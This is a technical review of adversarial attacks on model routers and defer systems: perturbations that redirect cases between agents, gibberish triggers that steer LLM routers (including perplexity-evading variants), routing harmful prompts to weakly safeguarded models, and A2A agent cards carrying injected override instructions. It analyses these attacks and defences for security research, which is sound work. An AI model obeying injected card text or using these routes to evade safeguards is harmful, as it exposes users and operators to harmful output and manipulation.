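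SARD computes this loss for each agent, multiplies it by the agent's aggregated cost, adds the results, and averages over the training cases. A further term discourages large parameters. Finding the most disruptive alteration takes a separate search for each agent on each case. With four agents and 40 steps per search, an image requires 160 extra passes through the router's network every time it comes up in training. Once trained, the router is no slower than an ordinary one, because it scores each case only once.

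### What the consistency bound promises

The theory behind SARD extends the idea of consistency to attacked inputs. In words, if the main model is nearly as good as it can be, and the router nearly minimizes the surrogate loss built on the ramp, then the system's worst-case deferral loss is also close to its minimum. For the logarithmic version, if the model is within $\epsilon_0$ of its best and the surrogate within $\epsilon_1$ of its own, the worst-case deferral loss is within

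$$\epsilon_0+\log(2)\,\epsilon_1\approx\epsilon_0+0.69\,\epsilon_1$$

With $\epsilon_0=0.02$ and $\epsilon_1=0.05$, the excess is at most about 0.055, so better training on the surrogate leads toward the right goal. The bound doesn't limit how bad the best achievable router is, and like the ordinary guarantee, it covers only the average. SARD doesn't certify for any individual patient that no allowed change to the X-ray would alter the router's choice.

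The simple form of the bound assumes that a flexible enough router can make the best stable choice for every case at once, but this assumption can fail. Suppose two X-rays differ by at most 16 gray levels at every pixel, and one should go to the specialist model and the other to the radiologist. An image halfway between them is an allowed alteration of both. The router can send that image to only one agent, so it must either choose the wrong agent for one of the original X-rays or change its choice when at least one of them is altered.

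The experiments also did not meet a condition of the proof that the smooth loss is an upper bound on the ramp loss. The proof requires $\nu$ to be at least $1/\rho$, but the experiments set $\rho$ to 1 and $\nu$ to 0.01 or 0.05. The bound motivated the method, but the evidence that the trained routers are robust comes from the tests.

### Three experiments

The paper's February 2025 preprint reports three experiments comparing SARD with an existing two-stage method that had no defense. Each experiment's results are averages over four runs.

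CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The main model was a small neural network, and the three experts were simulated. Each expert had a list of categories on which it was right 94% of the time, and it guessed at random on everything else. The lists covered 58, 47 and 5 categories, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew about the weak expert. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

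| | No attack | Untargeted | Toward main model | Toward 58-category expert | Toward 47-category expert | Toward 5-category expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended router | 72.8 | 17.2 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |
| SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| Targeted agent working alone | – | – | 61.0 | 53.9 | 45.1 | 5.8 |

In the bottom row, when the attacker targeted the main model or either of the stronger experts, the undefended system's accuracy was within half a point of that agent's own accuracy. This suggests that nearly every picture went to the chosen agent. When the attacker targeted the weak expert, accuracy fell to 13.4%, still above that expert's own 5.8%, so some pictures probably still reached better agents.

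SARD held up well against targeted attacks. It did worse against the untargeted attack, where it scored 49.8%, compared with 17.2% for the undefended router and 61.0% for the main model alone. By these figures, an operator who expected an untargeted attack on every picture would do better to use only the main model.

For California Housing, the task was to predict median house prices from district data. Three small networks acted as experts on the south, center and north of the state. The attacker could change each feature by up to 25% of the variance of the dataset's features. The measure is root-mean-square error, so lower is better:

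| | No attack | Untargeted | Toward southern expert | Toward central expert | Toward northern expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended router | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Targeted expert working alone | – | – | 1.23 | 1.85 | 0.91 |

Here SARD did not increase error on unaltered data, and attacks increased its error only slightly. But the attacks were much less effective than on CIFAR-100. If every district had gone to the central expert, the error would have been near 1.85, not 0.21. The researchers describe the northern expert as the weak one, although it has the lowest error of the three across the whole state.

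In the Pascal VOC experiment, the task was to find and label objects in photographs. One expert had trained on photos with animals and the other on photos with vehicles. The score is mean average precision, which measures how accurately a system identifies and locates objects. Working alone, the main model scored 39.5, the animal expert 17.2 and the vehicle expert 20.0.

| | No attack | Untargeted | Toward animal expert | Toward vehicle expert |
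|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended router | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 39.5 |

The targeted attacks again lowered the undefended system's score to almost exactly that of the chosen expert. The untargeted attack lowered it to 9.7, below what any agent scored alone. A system can do worse than all of its agents when the router chooses badly enough, for example by sending animal photos to the vehicle expert and vehicle photos to the animal expert.

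SARD's scores under attack are all within half a point of the main model's 39.5, possibly because the defended router sends most attacked photos to the main model. That would be a sensible way to fail, but accuracy scores alone can't confirm it. A full test would report where the router sent the cases as well as its accuracy, since a router that sent every photo to one agent would be perfectly robust but useless.

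### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments used human experts. The CIFAR-100 experts were simulated with random draws, and the others were neural networks. An expert simulated with random draws to be right 94% of the time on a category is equally reliable on sharp and blurred pictures. But a radiologist's mistakes cluster on difficult images, which may also be the ones the router is least certain about.

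The calculations also assume that altering the input affects only the router, so each agent answers as if it had seen the original. A change of 8 gray levels may well make no difference to a radiologist, but it could matter a great deal to a model. On CIFAR-100, the main model and the router even had the same type of network, so an image altered to fool the router might fool the model too. Montreuil and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an operator can protect each agent separately beforehand, which leaves the router as the new problem. The assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the routing question, but it probably makes the accuracies under attack optimistic for a complete system.

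The attacker in the tests searched for alterations with the same method that SARD uses in training. On CIFAR-100, the search took 40 steps, each one fortieth of the limit, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. A different search, or one designed around SARD's penalty, might do more damage. The experiments compare SARD only with undefended routers, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from SARD's particular loss and how much would come from any training on altered inputs.

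In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Montreuil and colleagues name expert overload as one of the dangers, but their main results measure accuracy or error. These measures can miss an attack that increases workload or cost, because the radiologist may read every diverted X-ray correctly.

### When the model and the router learn together

The researchers could treat the main model as fixed and unaffected in two-stage training, but not in one-stage training, where the model and the router learn together and an altered input reaches both. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at AISTATS 2026) extended the work to one-stage training.

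For classification, one network scores every possible answer and every expert on a single list. A one-stage hospital system might choose among "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "ask the radiologist". An attacker can cause a wrong diagnosis directly, block a needed referral, or force an unnecessary one. For numerical predictions, the router and the predictor remain separate, but the worst-case loss includes the predictor's error on the altered input. The outside experts still answer as if they had seen the original input.

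The new worst-case loss adds up the cost of every outcome that an attacker could reach. Suppose the patient has pneumonia, and the costs are 0 for the correct diagnosis, 1 for the wrong one, and 0.15 for asking the radiologist. If an attacker can move the system only between the correct diagnosis and the radiologist, the loss is 0.15. If the attacker can also reach the wrong diagnosis, the loss is 1.15. The two-stage loss is blunter because it assigns the same amount to any instability. In the earlier example, a router that an attacker can switch between the specialist model and the radiologist would have a new loss of 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 instead of 0.55, which is lower than the loss of a router that always picks the general model.

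The training methods, RERM-C for classification and RERM-R for numerical predictions, again use a smooth loss with a penalty on score changes, and they have similar consistency bounds. However, the gap between what the proof requires and what the experiments used is wider. For the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with ten categories and three experts, the proof requires a penalty coefficient of at least $\sqrt{12}\approx 3.5$, but the experiment used 0.002.

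Training also takes more computation, because it requires a separate search for a harmful alteration for each possible outcome. According to Montreuil and colleagues, one round of training takes $1+|\mathcal{A}|T$ passes per case, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of outcomes and $T$ is the number of search steps. With the 13 outcomes of CIFAR-10 and 40 steps, that would be 521 passes, compared with one for ordinary training.

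They ran four experiments, averaging three runs of each. Targeted attacks aimed at a randomly selected outcome. For the two image collections the figures are percentages correct:

| | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 82.67 | 27.47 | 19.80 |
| CIFAR-10, RERM-C | 75.60 | 52.00 | 68.67 |
| DermaMNIST, undefended | 83.39 | 30.82 | 27.08 |
| DermaMNIST, RERM-C | 81.80 | 71.12 | 80.65 |

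DermaMNIST consists of skin images in seven diagnostic classes, which makes it the closest of these tests to the hospital's problem. The defense also had its best image result on this dataset, losing 1.6 points on unaltered images and gaining 40 points under untargeted attack. The three experts were again simulated, each reliable on three of the seven classes.

On CIFAR-10, the experts were networks with only 36% to 39% accuracy, so most of the system's accuracy must have come from the jointly trained network. Under targeted attack, the undefended system was right 19.8% of the time. It would have been right about 16% of the time if every attack had succeeded and the targets had been spread evenly over the 13 outcomes, which suggests that most of the attacks succeeded.

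The other two experiments predicted numbers, so lower is better:

| | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, undefended | 9.96 | 18.08 | 56.74 |
| Communities and Crime, RERM-R | 12.09 | 12.13 | 19.67 |
| COIL 2000, undefended | 7.02 | 11.61 | 8.31 |
| COIL 2000, RERM-R | 7.39 | 7.41 | 7.40 |

The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.5 in the crime data and up to 2 in COIL 2000, a set of insurance customer records. If the researchers had standardized the features first, as is common, a limit of 2 would allow a large change of two standard deviations.

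The defended COIL 2000 system's error barely changes under any attack, but this may overstate how well the defense works. Three of the system's four experts have errors between 0.0741 and 0.0747. If the table above is in hundredths, which seems likely from the size of its numbers, the defended system's error is almost the same as that of any one of these three. A router that had learned to send nearly every case to one of them would produce similar figures.

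### Accuracy with and without an attack

In every experiment except California Housing, the defended system did worse than the undefended one when nobody was attacking. Some loss is to be expected because the penalty makes the router less sensitive to small differences between inputs, and some of those differences are real evidence about which agent should take the case. For example, a faint line on an X-ray may be the only sign of a fracture that the radiologist ought to see. Raising $\nu$ makes the router steadier but less responsive to such signs. Montreuil and colleagues suggest choosing $\nu$ by testing different values on held-out data.

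Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. On CIFAR-100, SARD gives up 5.8 points on each unaltered picture and gains 32.6 points on each picture under untargeted attack. The two balance when about 15% of pictures are under attack. The same calculation for the one-stage experiments, using squared errors for the numerical ones, gives the following:

| Experiment | Loss without an attack | Share of attacked cases at which the defense breaks even |
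|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5.8 points | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 points | 22% |
| DermaMNIST | 1.6 points | 4% |
| Communities and Crime | Error 21% higher | 21% |
| COIL 2000 | Error 5% higher | 6% |

If the hospital's figures resembled those for CIFAR-100, SARD would add about 58 errors per 1,000 unaltered X-rays. That is far more than the roughly six extra errors an attacker would cause in the undefended system by altering ten X-rays. With the DermaMNIST figures, SARD would add 16 errors per 1,000, still more than the roughly five that ten altered images would cause.

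The calculation assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the attacker doesn't care which patients they affect. An attacker who wants a particular patient misdiagnosed needs to alter only one X-ray, and a break-even point based on averages is a poor measure of that patient's risk.

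## Added text that changes which language model answers

Anyone who can type into a prompt can add a *trigger*, text meant to change the router's choice of model. The most useful triggers work on any request, because the attacker only has to find one and can then put it before every request.

### Finding one trigger for every request

Shafran and colleagues find triggers with a simple search that needs only the router's scores. It starts with ten copies of the same token. In each round, the attacker picks one position at random, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps the version with the highest score. The search runs for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if 25 rounds pass without improvement, and usually produces text that looks like gibberish. On the slowest of the four routers they attacked, it took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

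The attacker runs this search on the trigger alone, with no request attached. Shafran and colleagues found that adding a request to a high-scoring trigger often lowers the score, so the trigger must score far enough above the threshold to stay above it after the drop. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, an easy question scores 0.30, and the trigger scores 0.85 by itself. Together they might score 0.65, so the question goes to the strong model. With a trigger that scored only 0.55 by itself, the combined score might fall below the threshold.

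Gibberish alone causes part of the effect. Adding ten random tokens, without searching for effective ones, moved 97% of open-ended questions up to the strong model on one router, but only 6% of exam questions on another. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model router's internal representations of easy questions with triggers were close to those of complex questions.

Shafran and colleagues tested the attack on the four RouteLLM routers, with thresholds set to send about half of all requests to the strong model. The table gives the percentage of weak-model requests that the trigger moved up, averaged over ten triggers for each router:

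| Router | Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| Text classifier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Language model | 73 | 95 | 94 |

No request in these tests moved the other way, so an attacker can add the trigger to everything without checking which requests need it.

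The attacker doesn't need access to the target router either. Triggers taken from one router and used on the other three had an average success rate of 57% on the exam questions and 73% on the mathematics, compared with 91% and 98% on the original router. The results depended heavily on the pair of routers. On the exam questions, triggers from the matrix factorization router moved 82% of weak-model requests on the similarity router, but triggers from the text classifier moved only 16% on the matrix factorization router. Lengthening the triggers from ten tokens to 50 raised average success on unfamiliar routers from 70% to 84%.

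Triggers probably transfer between the routers because the routers learned similar signs of difficulty. All four routers come from the same project and were trained on largely the same votes, so this is an easy test for the attacker.

### Commercial routers and answer quality

Commercial services are a harder test, since their designs are secret. In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried 40 triggers from the open-source routers on three services, using 72 open-ended questions:

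| Service | Requests sent to the strong model before the attack | Effect of the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% of the rest moved up |
| NotDiamond, with GPT-4o as the strong model | 82% | 15–21% of the rest moved up |
| NotDiamond, with o1-mini as the strong model | 54% | 13–16% of the rest moved up |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of the 40 triggers moved every request up, and the others had no effect |

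Unify's router was trained on several open datasets labelled by a language model, so triggers do not seem to require a router trained on the same votes in order to transfer. The triggers were less effective on NotDiamond. The first row for that service may only reflect how few requests were left to move, but with o1-mini nearly half were available and the triggers still moved few of them. On OpenRouter, a successful trigger raised the bill for the 72 questions from $0.03 to $0.25. The researchers dropped a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to use the same model whatever list they gave it. All of these companies may have changed their routers since.

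A customer who wants strong-model answers at weak-model prices also needs the strong model to answer well despite the added gibberish, which it generally did. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the gibberish raised accuracy on school mathematics from 62–68%, depending on the router, to 85–90%. Refusals were very rare, though some answers mentioned a jumble of characters before addressing the question.

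### Why filtering by predictability fails

Gibberish should be easy to detect by its *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Even a small model such as GPT-2 can compute it. Shafran and colleagues tested perplexity as a filter on the school mathematics questions. For triggers from the similarity router, a cutoff of 55 caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

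They then changed the search to take the filter into account. Instead of maximizing the router's score $S(c)$ for a trigger $c$, the attacker maximizes

$$S(c)-\alpha\,\bigl|\mathrm{PPL}(c)-\rho\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}(c)$ is the trigger's perplexity, $\rho$ is the average perplexity of normal requests, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A trigger that scores 0.80 but misses the target perplexity by 40 gets 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. One that scores 0.70 and misses by 5 gets 0.65, so the search prefers it.

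With one of the new triggers, the same cutoff of 55 caught none of the altered requests. Across ten triggers per router, a randomly chosen altered mathematics request was still more surprising than a randomly chosen normal one about 66% to 71% of the time. For open-ended questions, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

Disguising the added text makes the attack less successful. On exam questions, the success rate fell from 90% to 59% on the similarity router and from 100% to 66% on the text classifier, but only from 78% to 74% on matrix factorization. A filter that lowers an attack's success rate by a third is worth having if it takes almost no resources to run, but it can't be the main defense.

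Two other defenses use a capable language model, one to judge whether each request looks natural and the other to rewrite it before routing. Both add a model call to every request, which reduces the savings that justified the router. Rewriting can also change what the user asked.

### Pushing requests down is harder than pushing them up

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study of the same four routers in January 2026, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They tested all three attacker aims: raising costs, lowering quality and bypassing safeguards. Their gray-box attacker uses Shafran and colleagues' search, and their box-free attacker has a language model write a readable trigger. Each figure below is the percentage of requests that switched to the attacker's preferred model, with the gray-box result first and the box-free result second:

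| Router | Raise costs (school mathematics) | Lower quality (school mathematics) | Bypass safeguards (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 99 / 90 | 74 / 39 | 23 / 14 |
| Matrix factorization | 99 / 63 | 95 / 77 | 92 / 63 |
| Similarity to past queries | 90 / 79 | 71 / 18 | 45 / 10 |
| Language model | 86 / 41 | 10 / 30 | 9 / 36 |

In almost every case, the easiest attack was to raise costs by sending requests to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding rare or garbled words makes a request look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants the strong model and hinders one who wants the weak model. This would explain why, on the language-model router, a readable trigger worked better than an optimized one at sending requests to the weak model.

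The matrix factorization router was by far the easiest to push toward the weak model. The optimized trigger lowered the system's mathematics score from 38 to 15, close to the weak model's score of 14. This fits the earlier finding that instructions to treat a query as complex had the opposite effect on this router.

Knowing more about the router did not always make the attack stronger. The white-box method uses the router's internal gradients and works directly only on the language-model router. It moved 69% of mathematics requests up, while the gray-box search moved 86%. Zhang and colleagues had optimized the white-box triggers on open-ended questions, and these triggers transferred less well to mathematics. An operator who tests only against the best-informed attacker may therefore underestimate the risk.

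### A detector that compares requests

Zhang and colleagues' defense, RerouteGuard, is a filter that runs before the router. They trained it on pairs of requests, which count as a match if both contain triggers or neither does. Some mismatched pairs contain the same question with and without a trigger, so the filter has to learn the effect of the trigger rather than the topic.

When a new request arrives, the detector pairs it with four known normal requests and decides whether each pair matches. It blocks the request if at least three of the four pairs don't match. The check takes about nine milliseconds.

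Comparing requests appears to matter, because when the researchers trained the detector to judge single requests, it wrongly flagged more than 85% of normal exam and mathematics questions. Having all four routers vote on where to send each request barely helped, because triggers that worked on one router usually worked on the others.

The detector RerouteGuard caught essentially all of the triggers in the main tests. Zhang and colleagues report its average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. It classified 96% of a separate set of difficult but legitimate questions correctly, which suggests it blocks about 4% of them. Even a 2.5% rate is high if attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests contained triggers, the detector would block those 10 and about 250 legitimate requests.

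The operator must also decide what to do with a flagged request. RerouteGuard drops it, but a hospital could hardly drop an X-ray. Sending every flagged request to the weak model would help an attacker who wanted the weak model to answer, and sending it to the strong model would help one who wanted to raise costs. It might be safer to remove any text the attacker could have written and route the request using the rest, such as the image and the department that sent it.

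Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who adapt to the detector. In the gray-box version, the search subtracted half of the detector's estimated probability of an attack from the router's score. None of these attacks succeeded. In the white-box version, where the attacker could also use the detector's gradients, 26% to 32% of attacks succeeded, depending on the router. Without the detector, at least 86% succeeded.

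That is a large improvement, but the adaptive tests are limited. The gray-box search used only one penalty weight. The researchers left out readable triggers, reasoning that writing them involves no feedback, but a real attacker could reword a trigger each time the system blocked it. The attack results also cover only triggers that send easy questions to the strong model, so it is unclear how well the detector catches attempts to send harmful requests to the weak one.

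### When the weak model has weaker safeguards

To test attacks on safeguards, Zhang and colleagues used 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 direct requests and four *jailbreak* versions of each, rewritten to get past a model's refusals. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, judged whether each answer was harmful. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts and GPT-4o to 10.4%. These figures measure how often the models complied, not how often the attack on the router worked.

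If a fraction $w$ of harmful prompts reaches the weak model, the system's overall rate is about

$$76w+10.4(1-w)$$

The formula gives 43% when half the prompts go to each model, and the four routers scored between 40% and 45% with no trigger. On the matrix factorization router, the gray-box trigger sent 96% of prompts to Mixtral, so GPT-4o's safeguards applied to only the remaining 4%. The formula gives 73.4% for that split, which is exactly what the researchers measured.

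The harmful prompts split evenly before the attack because the researchers set a separate threshold for them. A real service would set its threshold using ordinary traffic. With matrix factorization, a threshold of 0.10 split the harmful prompts evenly, but ordinary open-ended questions required 0.16. At 0.16, more than half of the harmful prompts would go to the weak model without any trigger.

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* reports that the matrix factorization router sent only 4% of 50 harmful requests to the strong model, while the text classifier sent 8% and the language-model router sent 48%. The weak model, Mistral 7B, complied with all 50 requests. GPT-4o refused the plain requests but complied with 60% of versions rewritten to be persuasive, so routing a harmful request to a strong model doesn't guarantee a refusal.

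These routers were trained to predict which model gives the better answer, without accounting for which model refuses harmful requests. Such requests are often short and plainly worded, so a router can easily classify them as simple questions.

### The claim about GPT-5's router

A security firm reported the "Respond quickly" attack on ChatGPT in August 2025, just after GPT-5 and its router launched. Many users had assumed they were using a single model, according to Fortune (2025).

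Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE* (2025) reports that a complex jailbreak failed on GPT-5's default setting but succeeded after the firm added a short preface asking for a quick, casual reply. The answer arrived very quickly. When the firm manually selected the Thinking model, ChatGPT worked for almost a minute and then refused. Adversa AI concluded that the preface had moved the request to a smaller model with weaker safeguards.

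The fast answer and the contrast with Thinking mode fit that explanation, but Adversa AI could not see which model had answered, and says so for one of its tests. The preface might also have made the same model more compliant, since jailbreaks work by changing a model's behavior. ChatGPT's answers also vary between attempts, and Adversa AI describes single examples rather than success rates. A better test would run the jailbreak many times on each fixed model, with and without the preface. If the preface worked when the model stayed the same, the result could be explained without the router. Outsiders could not inspect the router because, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes, OpenAI had not disclosed its architecture.

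OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* supports part of the claim. It says the router considers the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's explicit requests, such as to think harder, so the user's wording was meant to affect the choice of model. But the card contradicts Adversa AI's statement that the weaker models lacked safety training. OpenAI trained all GPT-5 models with "safe-completions", its method for preventing disallowed content. It also activated extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse for the Thinking model because it treated that model as highly capable in that area. Unequal safeguards are not always a mistake, since a less capable model may need fewer of them if the help it can give is less dangerous.

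Adversa AI's result seems to conflict with Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that telling a router to treat a request as complex mostly doesn't work. Two differences probably explain this. First, RouteLLM's trained scorers don't follow instructions, while OpenAI designed its router to take users' stated wishes into account. Second, Shafran and colleagues' instructions asked for the strong model, while Adversa AI's preface asked for speed. Zhang and colleagues' readable triggers moved 63% of harmful prompts to the weaker model on the matrix factorization router, so ordinary language can work even on a router that doesn't follow instructions.

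The same instruction can also have opposite effects on different requests. On the similarity router, all four of Shafran and colleagues' wordings moved all of the weak model's open-ended questions to the strong model. On school mathematics, the same wordings moved only 4% to 6% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, and sent 46% to 77% of the strong model's questions to the weak one. An attacker who can't see which model answers would have trouble telling whether an instruction had helped.

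OpenAI has since ended automatic switching to reasoning models on ChatGPT's free, $5, Plus and Pro plans. The first of these changes came on December 11, 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. On those plans, a preface asking for a quick reply no longer has a reasoning router to influence, but users can select the faster model themselves.

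Reaching a usage limit was another way to get a lighter model. At launch, according to OpenAI, smaller versions took over once a user reached the limit. In February 2026, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT still fell back to the Instant model when users ran out of credits for heavier ones. An attacker could use up the allowance on harmless questions and then make the harmful request without adding any trigger text.

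### Routing for security as well as usefulness

If routers send harmful requests to weak models because they were trained only on answer quality, one remedy is to train them on security too. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCRouter, a router trained on both. For each request, it chooses among 144 combinations of 12 models and 12 limits on answer length.

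The best model or response limit for security may not be the best for usefulness. In one set of tests, Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first for security and ninth for usefulness. Another model's usefulness score rose from 10% to 79% as its response limit increased to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at 120 tokens. A tight limit leaves enough room for a refusal but little for a harmful answer.

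SCRouter predicts two scores for each combination $a$ of model and length: usefulness, $Q_U$, and security, $Q_S$. A small classifier, which the researchers call a probe, estimates the probability $w$ that the request is security-sensitive. The combined score is

$$Q(a)=(1-w)\,Q_U(a)+w\,Q_S(a)$$

The router then weighs this score against the expected cost. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.3 for security, model B scores 0.6 and 0.9, and they cost the same. For a request with $w=0.1$, A gets 0.84 and B gets 0.63, so A answers. With $w=0.9$, A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.87, so B answers. The choice switches from A to B at $w=1/3$.

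To test this, the researchers built SCRouterBench, a set of 38,869 requests. About half are ordinary tasks, and the rest cover nine areas of security, including harmful requests, privacy and prompt injection. They ran every request through all 144 combinations. Measured across a range of costs, SCRouter closed 60.9% of the gap between choosing at random and always making the best choice, while the best existing router closed 48.0%. Most of the improvement came from the security requests, where SCRouter closed 72.0% of the gap and the other router 39.1%. On ordinary tasks, the difference was 3.5 percentage points.

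These percentages compare SCRouter with random choice, so they do not show how much better it is than using one good model for everything. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) made that comparison for other safety routers in *False Floors*. They picked the model that did best on training data and compared it with a router on kinds of harmful request that neither had been tuned on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the router reduced harm by only 0.007 with two models to choose from and 0.031 with 44. In 91% of the two-model tests, the router sent every request to the model they had picked. SCRouter may do better because it also controls the length of the answer, but showing that would require the same comparison.

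SCRouter's probe is another weak point. It detected 99.6% of security requests from sources seen in training but only 74.2% from other sources. SCRouter therefore treats about a quarter of security requests from unfamiliar sources as ordinary, even without an attack.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues report no attack on the probe, but one looks feasible. The probe is a simple classifier on top of a publicly available text encoder, so an attacker with a copy of the probe could probably run Shafran and colleagues' search to find text that lowers $w$. In the example above, lowering $w$ from 0.9 to 0.3 is enough to send a harmful request to model A. A saboteur could also raise $w$ on ordinary requests, so that users get a more cautious model or an answer that is too short.

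An operator could avoid this by giving every request the same $w$. In the researchers' tests, doing so reduced the share of the gap recovered from 60.9% to 54.0%, still more than the best existing router achieved. The router's predictions of usefulness and security would still depend on the text, so an attacker could target those instead.

### A minimum for every model a request can reach

No router or filter described here keeps every harmful request away from the least protected model. A low error rate helps less than it seems to, because attackers can reword a request and try again. If a router sends 5% of harmful requests to the least protected model, and each rewording is an independent attempt, an attacker has a 64% chance of reaching that model at least once in 20 attempts.

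Each model that a request could reach therefore needs safeguards good enough for the worst request the service might receive. This includes models that the policy would never choose for such a request, because an error, a trigger, a usage limit or the user's own selection could still send the request to them. An operator can check the safeguards by sending harmful test requests directly to each model and looking at the highest failure rate. In Zhang and colleagues' system, that rate would be 76%, whereas testing through the router would give about 43% and make the system look safer than it is.

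An operator can remove a model that fails or put the same safety filter around all of them, as Adversa AI recommends. If a filter caught 90% of harmful answers from either model, Mixtral's rate would drop from 76% to 7.6% and GPT-4o's from 10.4% to about 1%. Mixtral would still be the easier target, but the attacker would gain much less by reaching it. The filter also becomes a target, so the operator has to test it against people trying to get past it.

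Some attacks also arrive too late for a router to help, because a software agent can read hidden instructions in a web page or email after the router has chosen the model. On AgentDojo, a test of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points. They also found that attackers benefit from knowing which model they face. An attacker who chose wording to suit GPT-5.4 reduced how often the model visibly recognized a hidden instruction by 19.6 points. Someone who can steer a router to a chosen model also knows which model it is, though no experiment seems to have combined the two attacks.

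Using only the model that gives the fewest harmful answers can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. In Bhatti and Vaddina's pool of 44 models, the least harmful model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. In a hospital, such a model might decline to discuss a lethal dose with a pharmacist who needs to prevent one, so the operator has to set limits on both wrongful refusals and harmful answers.

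## Agents whose descriptions and messages influence the router

The triggers described so far arrive in a user's request. An orchestrator also reads agents' descriptions and, later, their replies. Either can change which agent gets the next task, and the people who write the descriptions often earn money when the orchestrator picks their agent.

### How an orchestrator finds and picks an outside agent

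An orchestrator can delegate work to another organization's agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The orchestrator doesn't see the agent's model, tools, memory or plan, so before the first call it has little information about the agent beyond its agent card.

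Suppose the hospital's orchestrator wants an outside agent to give a second reading of an X-ray. It goes through five steps:

1. It gets the web addresses of some candidate agents. A2A has no standard registry, so these may come from a catalog, a configuration file or the user.
2. It fetches each candidate's agent card, a small file that the provider publishes at a fixed location on its website.
3. It places the card's free text in the language model's context, next to the task.
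4. The model decides which agent to use, if any.
5. The orchestrator sends the task to the address listed in the chosen card and receives the result.

Version 1.0 of the protocol, finalized in March 2026, defines 14 fields for a card and requires eight. Most hold technical details such as addresses and file formats, but the agent's name, description, skills and provider contain free text. Each skill has its own description, tags and sample requests, and Ghumare calls the samples "closer to product copy than to documentation". According to A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, the orchestrator uses the card to judge whether an agent suits the task. But the protocol gives the skills no formal meaning, so the operator has to match tasks to agents with a language model or a hand-written routing table.

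Untrusted text enters at the third step, when a company that the hospital has never dealt with supplies part of the prompt that determines whether the hospital uses that company. This happens before anyone calls the agent, so safeguards that inspect an agent's replies or limit its permissions have not yet taken effect. The attacker needs only a domain name and a correctly formatted file. An attacker who breaks into an established provider's website can instead replace the provider's card and exploit the trust that the provider has earned.

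### Three kinds of misleading card

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales sort attacks of this kind into ten types, which fall into three families.

One family of attacks biases which agent the orchestrator selects. Researchers found a real example in the card of a cryptocurrency agent named Einstein, where ordinary promotional text included the statement that for certain requests "Einstein should be the top recommendation". Cruder versions contain a command for the orchestrator to ignore its previous instructions.

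In another family of attacks, a provider misstates its agent's skills, for example by advertising chest X-ray readings when it built the agent for dental images. Descriptions can also mislead when each one is honest. A skill that reads patient files and one that sends email both look harmless, but an agent with both can send patient records to anyone.

The third family of attacks evades checks. An attacker can replace some letters in a forbidden phrase with near-identical ones from another alphabet, so that a text search misses the phrase but a language model still interprets it correctly. An attacker can also hide an instruction in pages of harmless text.

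The boundary between manipulation and advertising is unclear. Einstein's card also included a claim of 94.7% accuracy. The same claim might be true on another agent's card, and nobody can tell from the card alone whether it is.

### What public cards contain

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 index of the web to find out how common such cards are. They found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Two people read each card independently and agreed on the labels for 300. After settling the other ten, they had labeled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one, apparently Einstein's, malicious.

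Openly malicious cards were therefore rare, at least in public. The total number of cards is surprisingly small, since A2A had more than 150 supporting organizations by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Many organizations probably use A2A internally or through private registries, so a survey of public websites would not find their cards. The labels also describe only the cards' text. Nobody checked whether the claims in the 282 benign cards were true, so a card with modest, well-written false claims would count as benign.

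### Checking a card before the orchestrator reads it

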